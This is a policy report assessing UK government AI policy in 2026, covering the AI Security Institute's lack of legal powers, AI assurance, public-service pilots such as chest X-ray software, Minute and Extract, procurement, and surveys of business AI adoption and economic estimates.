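A cross-party committee of MPs set out the case for a law in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised AISI but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Developers choose whether to give it access to a new model and whether to disclose an incident. If AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer can release it anyway. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of:

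- legal powers to inspect models
- independent checks on developers' safety claims
- controls on how developers use models internally before release
- compulsory reports of incidents
- powers to restrict or stop a model
- adequate protection for whistleblowers.

The MPs also argued that a law would help the economy, because people and businesses won't use AI widely unless they trust it. Ministers had made a similar point in January 2025, when they said legislation would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth".

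Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the opposite case to the BBC on 6 December 2026. He warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also rejected compulsory independent tests, because developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). Britain is a fairly small market, and a developer might release a model there late, or not at all, rather than meet special requirements.

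That is a real risk, but how serious it is depends on what the law requires. A licence for every new model could cause long delays. A duty to report serious incidents would be much less of a burden, and a developer would be unlikely to leave the country over it. Developers also face demands from larger governments. TLT reported that the White House had finalised a framework giving the US government early access to the most advanced models, and that new transparency duties under the EU's AI Act began on 2 August. If Britain asked for information that developers already prepare for others, complying would take fairly little extra work.

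Avoiding a law also doesn't guarantee access to advanced models. In June the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A peer told the Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem for supporters of a law, because Parliament can't recall a model once a foreign developer has published it. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan said these models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island", and that AI would be a central focus when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The committee wants a national law as well as an international agreement. An agreement could take years, and in the meantime Britain could require developers that operate there to report incidents.

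People who want AISI to have a firmer legal basis disagree about what powers it should have. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to turn it into a regulator that can enforce safety standards, and cites the government's promise of statutory status in support. But a statutory body doesn't have to be a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argued for an independent technical body without regulatory powers. Developers may be less open with testers who could later fine them. AISI could do the testing and leave enforcement to another body, though the enforcer would still need AISI's findings.

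In the same speech, Narayan argued that expertise matters as much as legislation. The minister compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when early laws protecting child workers achieved little until the government appointed factory inspectors in 1833. This is a good argument for AISI, but its staff need a developer's permission to gain access, whereas the inspectors had legal power to enter a mill.

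Ministers have not taken a consistent position. In a letter of 23 September to the committee's chair, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and in the October speech the minister promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

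Elle Smith (2026) writes in a comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that around the same time the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If that description is accurate, the clause would provide some of the access the committee wants, at least for cyber security. A power to test a model when officials see a threat is narrower than a rule that every advanced model must pass a test, so the clause doesn't flatly contradict Reynolds. But his warning that British rules could drive developers away would apply to both.

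### Assurance

AI assurance means testing and certifying that an AI system works as claimed. A hospital choosing between two programs for reading scans may have little evidence beyond the sellers' claims. An independent assessor could run both on the same scans and compare the errors.

In recommendation 29, Clifford asked for significant investment in new assurance tools, including government-backed ones. DSIT concentrated on developing a private assurance industry. In September 2025 it published a roadmap, introduced to MPs in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025). The department planned a consortium to lay the foundations of an assurance profession and an £11 million fund for new methods, due to open for applications in spring 2026. The government also announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement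 standards.

DSIT estimated that the assurance industry could, at best, add £18.8 billion to the economy by 2035 if it overcomes the current barriers to growth. £11 million is small by comparison.

If each assessor uses a different test, buyers can't compare certificates, and a seller can choose the assessor with the easiest test. The seller also usually pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Shared measurements should help with these problems, and a well-designed standard test would leave assessors less room for leniency.

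The greater difficulty may be finding customers. Accountants have steady auditing work because the law requires many companies to have an audit, but no general British law requires one for AI. The committee thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, and also wanted independent checks on developers' safety claims. Compulsory checks would give assurance firms work immediately, so Reynolds's rejection of compulsory tests also ruled out the most direct way to build the industry that recommendation 29 was meant to create.

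### The Alan Turing Institute

Recommendation 30 was only to consider how far the Alan Turing Institute could "drive progress at the cutting edge", help with the government's missions and bring in talented people from abroad. In its response, the government agreed to work with the institute and UKRI towards the same three aims and promised an update in autumn 2025. It did not specify a budget, a target or a change to the institute's role. The January 2026 progress report doesn't mention the institute.

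## AI in public services

Sixteen of Clifford's recommendations, numbers 31 to 46, are about the government's own use of AI. Clifford wanted officials to look for work that AI could help with, test tools cheaply, and spread the ones that succeeded. By late 2026, about half of England's NHS trusts, which run hospitals, had software that reads chest X-rays, and every English council could use Extract, which turns old planning documents into data. But Minute, which writes up meetings, was closed to new councils while officials rebuilt it, and AI tutors for schools were still in development.

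A tool can be widely used without helping many people. The X-ray software has been tested the most rigorously of the four, and in a large trial, using it to move worrying scans up the queue did not lead to earlier cancer diagnoses.

### What each stage needs

Consider how "Scan > Pilot > Scale" would work for a hospital with a backlog of X-rays. Someone who understands current AI first has to hear about the backlog and recognise that software might help. A small team then needs real X-rays to test the software on, and enough money to start within weeks. If the test goes well, dozens of other hospitals have to buy the software, connect it to their own computers and train their staff. In the Plan, Clifford asked for different things at each stage:

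| | Scan | Pilot | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | An AI lead for each government mission; a team that follows the technology | People who can build prototypes quickly; outside experts on at least 75% of private pay | Support from senior officials |
| Purchasing | Regular talks with suppliers and start-ups | Small contracts awarded quickly, with more checks as spending grows | National tenders that are open to new companies |
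| Shared software and data | – | Datasets, language models and computing power for experiments | Common AI systems; open code that others can reuse |
| Money | – | Small sums, including payments to start-ups that get through each round of a contest | Central funding |

The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team inside government that builds AI tools, carries out much of the first two stages. It created Minute and developed Extract with the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG). By January 2026 it also had what the government calls an "AI scan function", a single point of contact for companies with something to offer. On hiring, ministers had promised to build on the Incubator's existing work, but they did not mention Clifford's benchmark for pay in their response.

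Scaling has been less organised, partly because ministers promised only to scope a scaling service. The NHS has its own fund for X-ray software, while MHCLG has taken on Minute and Extract. In January 2025 ministers named the Caddy pilot as an early candidate for expansion, but it does not appear in the progress report.

### Chest X-rays

After a patient has a chest X-ray, the software analyses the image and marks anything that looks abnormal. Hospitals can use the result to move a suspicious X-ray to the front of the queue or to give a second opinion to the person reading it. A radiologist or specially trained radiographer still makes the decision.

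NHS England, the health service's national body, announced the AI Diagnostic Fund in June 2023, before the Plan, with £21 million for 66 trusts, or about £320,000 each. Clifford cited it as a model for the national tenders in recommendation 40, and wrote that it was significantly speeding up the spread of AI. But *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) found that only 24 of the 66 trusts were using their tools by November 2024, 17 months after the announcement.

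The pace had picked up by January 2026, when Starmer wrote that one-third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans, were "AI-assisted". The numbers are consistent, since NHS England's *AI Diagnostic Fund* page puts the total at more than 600,000 chest X-rays a month, or 7.2 million a year. But the government's infographic describes the same X-rays as "AI enabled", which might mean only that the software had processed the image. Neither document shows how often the software changed what the person reading the X-ray reported.

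In June 2026 ministers announced another £20 million to bring the software to every trust in England by 2029.

### Whether patients get a diagnosis sooner

The best evidence on speed comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analyses 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff. AI software moved abnormal X-rays up the queue on randomly chosen days and left the queue unchanged on the rest. Staff could see the AI's findings on all days, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the order.

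| Median time from X-ray | With AI priority | Without AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| To the written report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The trial can't entirely rule out an effect on diagnosis, because only 558 patients had lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues estimated that diagnosis took 2% less time with AI prioritisation, but the plausible range ran from 17% less to 16% more. Their result for CT scans, based on over 13,000 patients, is much more precise and also shows no meaningful gain. They advised hospitals not to use the queue-changing feature for this group of patients.

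The AI saved 13 hours in a process that takes about a month and a half. After the report, the patient still needs a CT scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza told the hospital trust that led the trial (UCLH (2026)). National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that quickly.

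Faster reports can help if the rest of the hospital acts on them quickly. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, a radiographer read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with worrying results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

AI may be more useful as a second opinion, which the trial was not designed to test. For 53 of the 558 cancer patients, the software had marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had marked the X-ray as abnormal. Some of the 53 might have learned of their cancer months earlier if a doctor had acted on the AI's warning.

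Acting on every warning would create a lot of extra work, though. The software and the human report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and expert reviewers found something that needed action in only 24% of those cases. When the two disagreed, the software was especially prone to false alarms about opacities, cloudy patches that can have many causes. The reviewers judged 59% of its opacity marks to be wrong. Staff who read the X-rays may start to ignore correct warnings if they see too many false ones.

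A separate evaluation studied the tools in routine hospital use. Three of its researchers, interviewed in the Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), said the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, where they could measure this. Staff mostly liked the tools and found them reassuring. But the number of patients sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and the researchers weren't sure why. Costs were lower and patients' health was slightly better than just before the hospitals introduced AI, but the researchers called the health gain "negligible". Other changes in the hospitals could also explain a difference that small.

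Ministers described the results very differently three months later. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* said that more than 4 million people had received a faster lung cancer diagnosis or all-clear because of the tools. That figure appears to count everyone whose X-ray went through the software. The press release also said radiologists now took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". If the first average covers all cases and the second only the most complex, the two are not comparable. The release does not explain how the data was collected.

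The case for extending the programme is still reasonable, because the software seems affordable and may catch cancers that people miss. But ministers called the technology "proven" and mainly emphasised speed. On the current evidence, hospitals might gain more speed by spending some of the £20 million on CT appointments.

### Minute

Minute records a meeting, or accepts an existing recording, and transcribes it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then summarises the transcript in the format the user needs, such as official minutes. Social workers were among the most enthusiastic users because they have to write long reports and assessments after talking to people.

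In 2025 the Incubator chose 25 councils from 52 applicants for a six-week trial. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*, a report by the body that represents councils, covers the 22 that took part and their 400 or more users. Many users said Minute saved them time, and some said it halved the time they spent on notes. One council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the type of meeting. Minute cost less than £3 per user per month to run.

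These are users' own estimates, and the councils had volunteered. When it launched the trial, the UK government relied on a more striking figure from early tests in central government, that Minute saves an hour of paperwork for every hour-long meeting. More than a year later, in September 2026, the Incubator still said on its web page *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* that it had not finished checking this analysis or published it.

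By January 2026 Minute had 1,000 users, still in 22 councils, so its growth since the trial had apparently come from more users within the same councils. It then closed to new councils. MHCLG is rebuilding it as Local Transcribe, starting with housing officers. According to MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), the ministry hopes to have about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of March 2027. If it succeeds, Local Transcribe will have about as many users as Minute had 14 months earlier, possibly in fewer councils.

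There is a good reason for this slow progress. A housing officer may need to record a conversation during a home visit on a phone with no signal, and the notes may contain very sensitive information about a family. An error in a homelessness case could affect whether someone gets a home, so it matters more than an error in the minutes of a routine meeting. MHCLG therefore wants an officer to check every draft before it goes on file, and plans to test the software continuously for accuracy and for bias against particular groups.

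MHCLG also plans to measure how long officers spend on case notes and how large their backlogs are before and after they get the tool. That should be better evidence than users' estimates. If the results are good, any English council that wants Local Transcribe for housing may be able to start enrolling in spring 2027 at the earliest.

### Extract

Many planning rules exist only on paper or in scanned files. A tree preservation order, which protects particular trees from felling, might consist of a typed page, a hand-drawn map and handwritten corrections. Someone who wants to build an extension needs to know whether the map shows a tree in their garden.

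Extract uses Google's Gemini model to read the text and find the relevant shapes on the map. It then matches points such as road junctions to a modern map to work out where the shapes are. An officer compares the result with the original, corrects any mistakes and exports it to the council's system and a national planning website. At launch, Extract handled tree preservation orders, conservation areas and Article 4 directions, which remove some of the usual rights to alter a building without planning permission.

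The government's infographic gives Extract's speed as two minutes per document. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) compares this with up to two hours for an officer working by hand, which would be a saving of 98%. The UK government's *AI tool to slash planning decision times as government accelerates push* gives a more realistic estimate, based on trials at 20 planning authorities, that the average council will save about 255 of the 500 or more hours the work would otherwise take, or roughly half.

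Much of the gap is probably the time officers spend checking. They had to make only minor edits in about two-thirds of cases, so the other third presumably needed more work. Halving the time a tedious job takes is still a good result for a tool that councils can use for free.

Extract also went from announcement to national launch in a year. Starmer introduced it in June 2025, and the Incubator opened it to every English council on 4 June 2026, roughly meeting its spring deadline. Much of that year went on work that had little to do with AI. MHCLG's *Extract* (2026), an April progress update, describes visits to watch council officers at work, an accessibility audit, privacy and security approvals, and preparing the ministry's own systems to run the service.

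About two weeks after the launch, 50 planning authorities were using Extract, and it had processed over 1,000 documents. That is a promising start, but it averages only about 20 documents per authority, and Extract was not yet in use everywhere even though it was available to every council.

The effect on planning decisions is less certain. In *Building better planning*, the Incubator says that modern planning software has cut processing times by 45% and invalid applications by 60%. Extract can supply data to such software, but those gains came from the software. A council that converts its old maps and changes nothing else will have better records, but its applicants may not notice a difference. MHCLG warned from the beginning, in *Extract* (2025), that people would have more hard work to do after the AI had finished.

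### AI tutoring

The tutoring programme is at a much earlier stage. The software is meant to help pupils when they get stuck, work out which topics they need to practise, and show teachers where the class has gaps. Richer families can pay for a human tutor, so a good AI tutor might narrow the difference between their children and others.

The UK government said in January 2026 that the AI tools could support up to 450,000 children a year on free school meals in years 9 to 11, when pupils are about 13 to 16. That figure does not measure current use. The government planned to make the tools available to schools by the end of 2027. Starmer listed the announcement of trials among the year's achievements, although the government had not yet chosen any companies.

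The UK government invited up to eight companies to start testing AI tutoring tools in schools in summer 2026, in *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The Department for Education (DfE) chose eight suppliers and published contract details in July. An earlier DfE notice estimated the contracts' total value at £1.5 million before tax, over about two years. If the companies share that equally, each will get less than £190,000, so they will probably have to put in a lot of their own money.

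DfE's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme* (2026), the official contract notice, says that the companies will also own the intellectual property in any prototype and that it "will not be widely shared". This gives them a reason to invest, but departs from Clifford's preference for open code that other public bodies can reuse. If a tool works, schools or the government may have to pay for it again.

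There was little evidence to support a promise about results. In *DfE's AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*, an article for the education newspaper *Schools Week*, Chantler-Hicks (2026) reported experts' warnings that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". The DfE rightly plans to measure the effect on pupils' learning in school trials first. Time spent with the software would be a poor substitute for test results, because a pupil may enjoy using a tutor that gives away the answers too easily.

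### Fraud, letters and strokes

The UK government also claimed in its January infographic that new AI tools had cut the time needed to spot fraud risks by 80%, and that AI scans 25,000 letters to the government every day to identify vulnerable people faster. The infographic gives a source for its figures on X-rays and Extract, but not for these two.

Even if both numbers are accurate, they measure only speed and activity. A fraud risk is a weakness that someone might exploit, such as a grant scheme that doesn't check applicants' identities. Finding one sooner saves no money until officials fix it. One of the letters could be from a person in serious trouble, and finding it quickly might be very valuable. But judging the tool would require knowing how many such letters it finds, how many it misses, and how soon someone replies.

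Liz Kendall's claim about strokes matters more, because brain tissue dies while a patient waits. She wrote in the foreword to the progress report that the NHS was "already using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients". AI can plausibly help by analysing brain scans quickly, so that doctors can decide on treatment. But in the foreword she doesn't name the hospitals or the study, give the times before and after, or say whether patients recovered better.

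Hospitals often change several things when they introduce new software, including staffing and how they transfer patients, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of all these changes to AI. The experience with lung cancer is a good reason to ask for a trial. In June 2026 the government announced £8.1 million to test six other technologies in the NHS, for conditions that include stroke.

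### Buying AI more quickly

In recommendation 38, Clifford proposed that government buy AI in stages, with a small contract for a trial and larger ones for the tools that succeed. A department can buy office furniture by describing what it wants and choosing the best offer, but this works badly for AI because nobody knows in advance how well a tool will do the job, and a better one may appear before the department has signed the contract. He also wanted contracts to include "contemplation" clauses, which would require suppliers to regularly consider newer technology and adopt it.

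The Procurement Act 2023, which came into force in 2025, helps with the first of these by letting public bodies design their own contests and judge live demonstrations as well as written bids. By January 2026 the government had developed what it calls AI Accelerator Tenders, which are meant to produce a tool that works across a region within six months.

A tool for planning decisions shows how fast the new rules can work. It sorts and summarises householders' applications and gives the planning officer a first assessment. The government hopes it will cut the average decision time from eight weeks to four. Officials published the tender in November 2025, awarded the £8.2 million contract in February, and began trials in May, six months after the tender. The trials were in three councils (Barnet, Camden and Dorset), whereas the January target had been trials on a "regional scale". Up to ten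 more councils may join, and a national launch is planned from 2027.

The contract went to Google Cloud and Google DeepMind, with the AI company Faculty as delivery partner. Faculty's chief executive is also chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture. The companies may well have made the best bid, but Clifford hoped that faster purchasing would bring in start-ups and other new suppliers, and this contract is not evidence of that.

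Since January 2026, the government has also had an AI Commercial Strategy. It gives priority to buying products from the market and to "challenge-led" purchasing, in which officials describe a problem and companies propose solutions. The Incubator's best-known work departs from this approach, since its staff built Minute and Extract inside government. Buying is usually faster if a good product exists. Building gives the government control of the code and can be cheap to run, as Minute was, but somebody has to maintain the software for years.

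When asked who should host Minute in future, 41% of councils that had tried it preferred central government, 23% favoured an open-source approach and none wanted a commercial host.

### What stops pilots from spreading

Every council or hospital that adopts an AI tool must check that it is safe and lawful, and many repeat work that others have already done. In the Minute trial, each of the 22 councils carried out its own checks on privacy, equality and security. Only 14% finished within two weeks, and 41% took more than a month, although the trial lasted only six weeks. The Local Government Association wants a national framework with standard forms. Councils would still need to use their own judgement, but they would not each have to write their own version of the same document.

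Incompatible computer systems are another obstacle. Some councils stayed out of the Minute trial because the tool did not work with their secure networks or login systems. The NHS has the same problem on a larger scale. Naomi Fulop, a senior researcher on the evaluation of the AI Diagnostic Fund, said the NHS consists of hundreds of organisations with "different clinical requirements and different IT systems" (Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*).

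AI software can cost much less than the staff time it takes up. According to the Nuffield Trust interview, hospitals often asked clinicians or computer specialists with little experience of running such projects to introduce AI, sometimes on top of their normal work. This delayed the start in some places. One hospital had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt. In the Minute trial, 64% of councils described their staff's digital skills as at least a moderate barrier. The time needed to find staff also contributed to the delays DSIT reported to the Public Accounts Committee, including delays to its work on how departments buy AI.

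Poor data makes it hard to find out whether a tool works. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, one of the Nuffield Trust researchers, was most surprised by how badly equipped many hospitals were to monitor the effects of AI. Their ability to monitor those effects did not seem to have influenced which hospitals got money from the fund. Pilot and scale are supposed to be separate stages so that officials can drop the tools that fail, but they can't tell which tools have failed if nobody has measured the results.

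The government's main answer is to do more of the work centrally. MHCLG runs Extract for every council and is building the security and data protection for Local Transcribe once, for everyone. This is a sensible response to the problems with approvals and computer systems, and Extract's quick start suggests it can work. It is harder to copy in the NHS, where the software has to fit each hospital's equipment and routines. The June announcement doesn't show how much of the £20 million, if any, will pay for project managers, better data or extra CT scans.

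## AI use by businesses

Recommendations 47 to 49 concern ordinary firms that might use AI. Clifford wanted AI Sector Champions, help for small firms and every region, and a place for AI in the Industrial Strategy, the government's plan for the industries it most wants to grow. By June 2026, about 35% of British firms with ten or more staff used some form of AI, up from 12% in late 2023, but few used it extensively. The government announced its main package of help only in June 2026.

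### Who uses AI, and who sees no need

DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 private firms with at least five staff by phone between February and May 2025. It found that 16% used AI, another 5% planned to, and 80% had no plans to (the figures add up to 101% because of rounding).

The latest official survey is from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which got replies from 38,637 businesses in June 2026. The business department repeated DSIT's survey between January and April that year, with 3,503 interviews, and published the results in October as *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*.

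| Share of firms using AI | DSIT, early 2025 | ONS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 16% (five or more staff) | 35% (ten or more staff) |
| Smallest firms (under ten staff) | 14% | 28% |
| Largest firms | 36% | 49% |
| Information and communication | 43% | 58% |

Construction is near the bottom in both surveys. ONS found that 13% of construction firms used AI, and DSIT found that 88% of the construction firms it surveyed had no plans to use it.

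About half the firms DSIT surveyed (51%) did not see AI as relevant to them. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) describes the most common barrier, cited by 71% of firms, as "a lack of identified use cases". DSIT's report calls it a lack of identified *need*, which is a different problem. An example from a similar business might help a manager who can't work out where to use AI, but a six-person roofing company may have considered AI and correctly decided that it had little to gain. The second most common barrier was a lack of skills, at 60%.

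Among firms that already used AI, 75% told DSIT that it had improved their workforce's productivity. When DSIT asked separately whether employees' overall productivity had risen since the firm adopted AI, 56% said yes. Revenue had not changed at 77% of these firms and had risen at 12%. These are firms' own estimates. Time that employees save by using AI doesn't increase revenue unless the firm finds a profitable use for it.

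ONS also found that most use was limited. Firms with AI used an average of 1.6 types, up from 1.4 in 2023. Only 10% of AI-using firms, or about 3.5% of all firms with ten or more staff, said they used it extensively. Around half of AI-using firms reported no effect on staff numbers.

### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys in 2026 put the share of firms using AI anywhere from a fifth to nearly nine-tenths:

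| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms, reported by SME Web | 1,320 micro and small businesses | 21% use AI regularly |
| British Chambers of Commerce | 668 firms, online | 54% use AI |
| National Bureau of Economic Research, cited by ONS | Senior executives | 71% use at least one AI technology |
| Intuit, reported by Business Quarter | Small businesses | 88% use AI regularly |

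The figures vary partly because the surveys sampled different firms. According to the British Chambers of Commerce's *Major jump in tech adoption*, 31% of the firms in its survey were manufacturers and the rest were in services. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) reports the highest figure, from Intuit, which sells accounting software. Firms that answer an online questionnaire or a software company's survey probably use more technology than average. But SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a figure about a quarter of Intuit's for a similar question, so at least one of the two samples must be far from typical.

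Survey estimates also depend on who answers for the firm. DSIT's interviewers spoke to the person in charge of technology, who may not know that colleagues use a chatbot on their own phones. ONS found that 55% of workers used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms used it. Executives, by contrast, tend to count any use in the company.

Estimates of AI use in finance vary widely depending on which firms are counted. In the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the sector's Champions cite figures of 21%, from DSIT, and about 75%, from a 2024 survey by the FCA and the Bank of England. DSIT's category includes real estate and many small businesses, while the FCA and the Bank surveyed financial firms. The ONS excludes finance and insurance.

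Trends within a single survey are more reliable than comparisons between surveys, and these trends show that use is growing fast. ONS's figure almost tripled in under three years. The Chambers' figure rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025 and 54% in 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026). The growth began before Clifford wrote the Plan. The government's main support package can't have caused the increase, because the government launched it only days before ONS collected its June figures.

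### How help is meant to reach a firm

The Industrial Strategy covers eight sectors, each with its own plan. The plan for professional and business services, which include law, accountancy and consultancy, came with a £150 million package. According to RSM UK's *Professional and Business Services key to AI adoption*, part of the package extends Made Smarter, a programme that helps firms adopt new technology. A small accountancy firm would get help through the extended programme or one of the sector's five regional hubs.

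The Champions are senior people who work in the industries they advise. Two of the eight Champions cover financial services, so their plans cover seven of the strategy's eight sectors. The Champions have no budgets of their own. Their job is to find out what stops firms from using AI, recommend changes and persuade other companies to follow.

Ministers announced the money at an AI Adoption Summit on 8 June 2026. According to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the package was worth more than £200 million, including:

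- £100 million for Innovate UK's BridgeAI programme
- £53 million for new schemes, including more "Tech Towns" like the one in Barnsley
- £5 million for each of the five AI Growth Zones, to help local firms adopt AI and train staff.

These items add up to £178 million. Another £20 million is for a new body on early careers, although that may be part of the £53 million. Not all the money was new, because DSIT had already promised each zone up to £5 million in November 2025.

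BridgeAI matches businesses with British AI companies that might solve their problems. For example, a food manufacturer that wastes ingredients could apply with a start-up that predicts demand for a grant to test the software in its working factory. The test would reveal mistakes and any difficulties with old machines. Innovate UK's experts can also help with skills and with checking that the system works.

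The scheme is meant to make British firms more productive and to find customers for British AI companies. These aims can conflict, because the best product for a manufacturer may be American. The scheme also helps only firms interested enough to apply. If the average project received £100,000, the fund would pay for 1,000 tests, in a country with more than a million employers. The scheme's wider effect therefore depends on other firms hearing about the results and copying them.

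The local schemes and peer networks are meant to help firms learn from similar businesses. The government cited a review of research which found that firms generally benefit from this kind of support. The government also noted that the best-managed firms are far more likely to adopt AI. Those firms are the most likely to apply for grants too, so the money could easily go to companies that would have adopted AI anyway.

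### Manufacturing

The government published six of the Champions' plans on the day of the summit. In *AI Adoption Plan*, Dungey (2026) argued that Britain has plenty of AI for manufacturing but no clear route for getting it into factories. Three-quarters of manufacturers have tried an AI pilot, but most struggle to expand it, according to HVM Catapult (2026), the network of research centres where Dungey is chief technology officer.

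AI is hard to introduce in factories. A program that predicts when a machine will break down needs readings from that machine, which may be 30 years old and have no sensors. A false alarm stops the production line, and a missed fault could injure someone. Factories therefore need much stronger evidence before they rely on a new system than offices do, where a worker can delete a chatbot's bad paragraph.

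Dungey borrowed Clifford's method of "Scan > Pilot > Scale" and adapted it:

1. A single national "front door" helps a manufacturer choose a problem, check whether it is ready for AI and find funding.
2. The manufacturer tries the system in a regional test centre that resembles a real factory.
3. Small firms get a fast track to products that already work elsewhere, and "lighthouse" factories show suppliers and competitors how they use AI across a whole site.

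Government and industry would share the cost of a small first phase and continue only if it raised productivity and attracted private money. This is a sensible safeguard against paying for unsuccessful pilots. But Dungey did not estimate the cost or set a target for the number of factories. The plan also relies partly on the Catapult, so Dungey's employer has an interest in it.

### Financial services

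The plan for financial services, by Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, followed on 14 July. They found that financial firms mostly like the existing rules but struggle to work out how those rules apply to AI. Guidance is scattered among several regulators, and small firms find it hard to get into the FCA's trials. The first of the plan's ten recommendations is for regulators to make this help clearer and easier to find, perhaps through a single support hub.

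The plan is more ambitious on financial advice, which only about 9% of adults get from a regulated adviser. Someone deciding whether to pay off a mortgage or save for retirement can get a personal answer from a general chatbot. A bank that offered the same service would have to meet strict standards and might owe compensation for bad advice. The Champions want the FCA to review how chatbots affect consumers and competition, and the government to decide whether the rules should change. Both Champions work for banks that would gain from tighter rules on chatbots or looser rules for banks, but the risk to customers is still real.

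They also recommended that the government consider bringing the largest AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' supervision, because many banks depend on the same few suppliers, so one failure could affect them all. Firms would share reports of AI mistakes and near misses without being named. Another theme is payments by AI agents. If an agent buys the wrong flight, current rules don't make clear whether the customer, the bank or the agent's developer should pay.

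### The other plans and the government's reply

The UK government's *AI Champions' Adoption Plans* (2026) summarises the other five:

| Sector | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Clean energy | An interim plan, with a full review of electricity networks due in summer 2026 |
| Creative industries | Use AI to support human work rather than replace it; a toolkit, grants and places to test tools |
| Digital and technologies | A library of successful uses; a framework for adopting AI; an alliance to protect entry-level jobs |
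| Life sciences | More computing power; secure access to NHS data; human control of important decisions |
| Professional and business services | Tools to check a firm's AI security and model the effects of adopting AI |

*AI Adoption Plan* (Sayed, 2026) describes how staff in professional services use AI to do the same tasks faster, but their firms don't reorganise the work around it, so the savings stay with individuals. The same problem probably exists well beyond that sector. For small firms, Sayed proposes a "digital twin", a model of the business that lets the owner try out different levels of AI use before spending money. The model will be only as good as its assumptions about productivity, for which the evidence is still thin.

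Davies (2026), in *AI Adoption Plan*, gave an example of AI saving time. The animation studio Aardman uses a tool called Copycat to find and fix faulty frames, and the tool now does 70% to 80% of that job. Davies also warned that in other creative work, writing prompts and correcting errors can use up the time AI saves.

In June the government welcomed the plans but said they were independent and not formally part of its strategy. It promised to meet the Champions every quarter and immediately put £20 million into one proposal, the alliance on entry-level jobs. In July it accepted all the recommendations that the finance plan addressed to government, according to the official page for Rees and Dhawan (2026), *AI Adoption Plan*. Burnham became Prime Minister a week later, so new ministers have to carry out the recommendations.

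The Cabinet Office updated its page of plans in November, but only to correct figures on AI use in the creative industries. The page still linked to the interim response from June.

### What AI could add to the economy

The Plan's £400 billion by 2030, from Public First's report for Google, is one of several very different estimates. The UK economy produces about £2.5 trillion a year, judging by Davies's figures for the creative industries, which gives a sense of their size:

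| Estimate | Amount | Share of the current economy |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, from OECD research | £55 billion to £140 billion by 2030 | 2% to 6% |
| Public First for Google | £400 billion by 2030 | 16% |
| techUK | £550 billion | 22% |
| Boston Consulting Group | Up to £1 trillion over ten years | 4% a year if it is a running total |

The OECD estimated that AI could raise British productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and the government converted this into pounds. To make the economy 16% larger over the seven years from Public First's 2023 report to 2030, AI would have to add about two percentage points of growth every year, well above the OECD's range. The gap is smaller if the £400 billion includes benefits that don't count as output, such as time people save at home.

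techUK cited £550 billion as the "AI opportunity at stake" without giving a date or a method, so it is hard to compare with the others. Boston Consulting Group's trillion sounds the most extravagant but may be among the more modest. Spread over ten years, it averages £100 billion a year, which is within the government's range.

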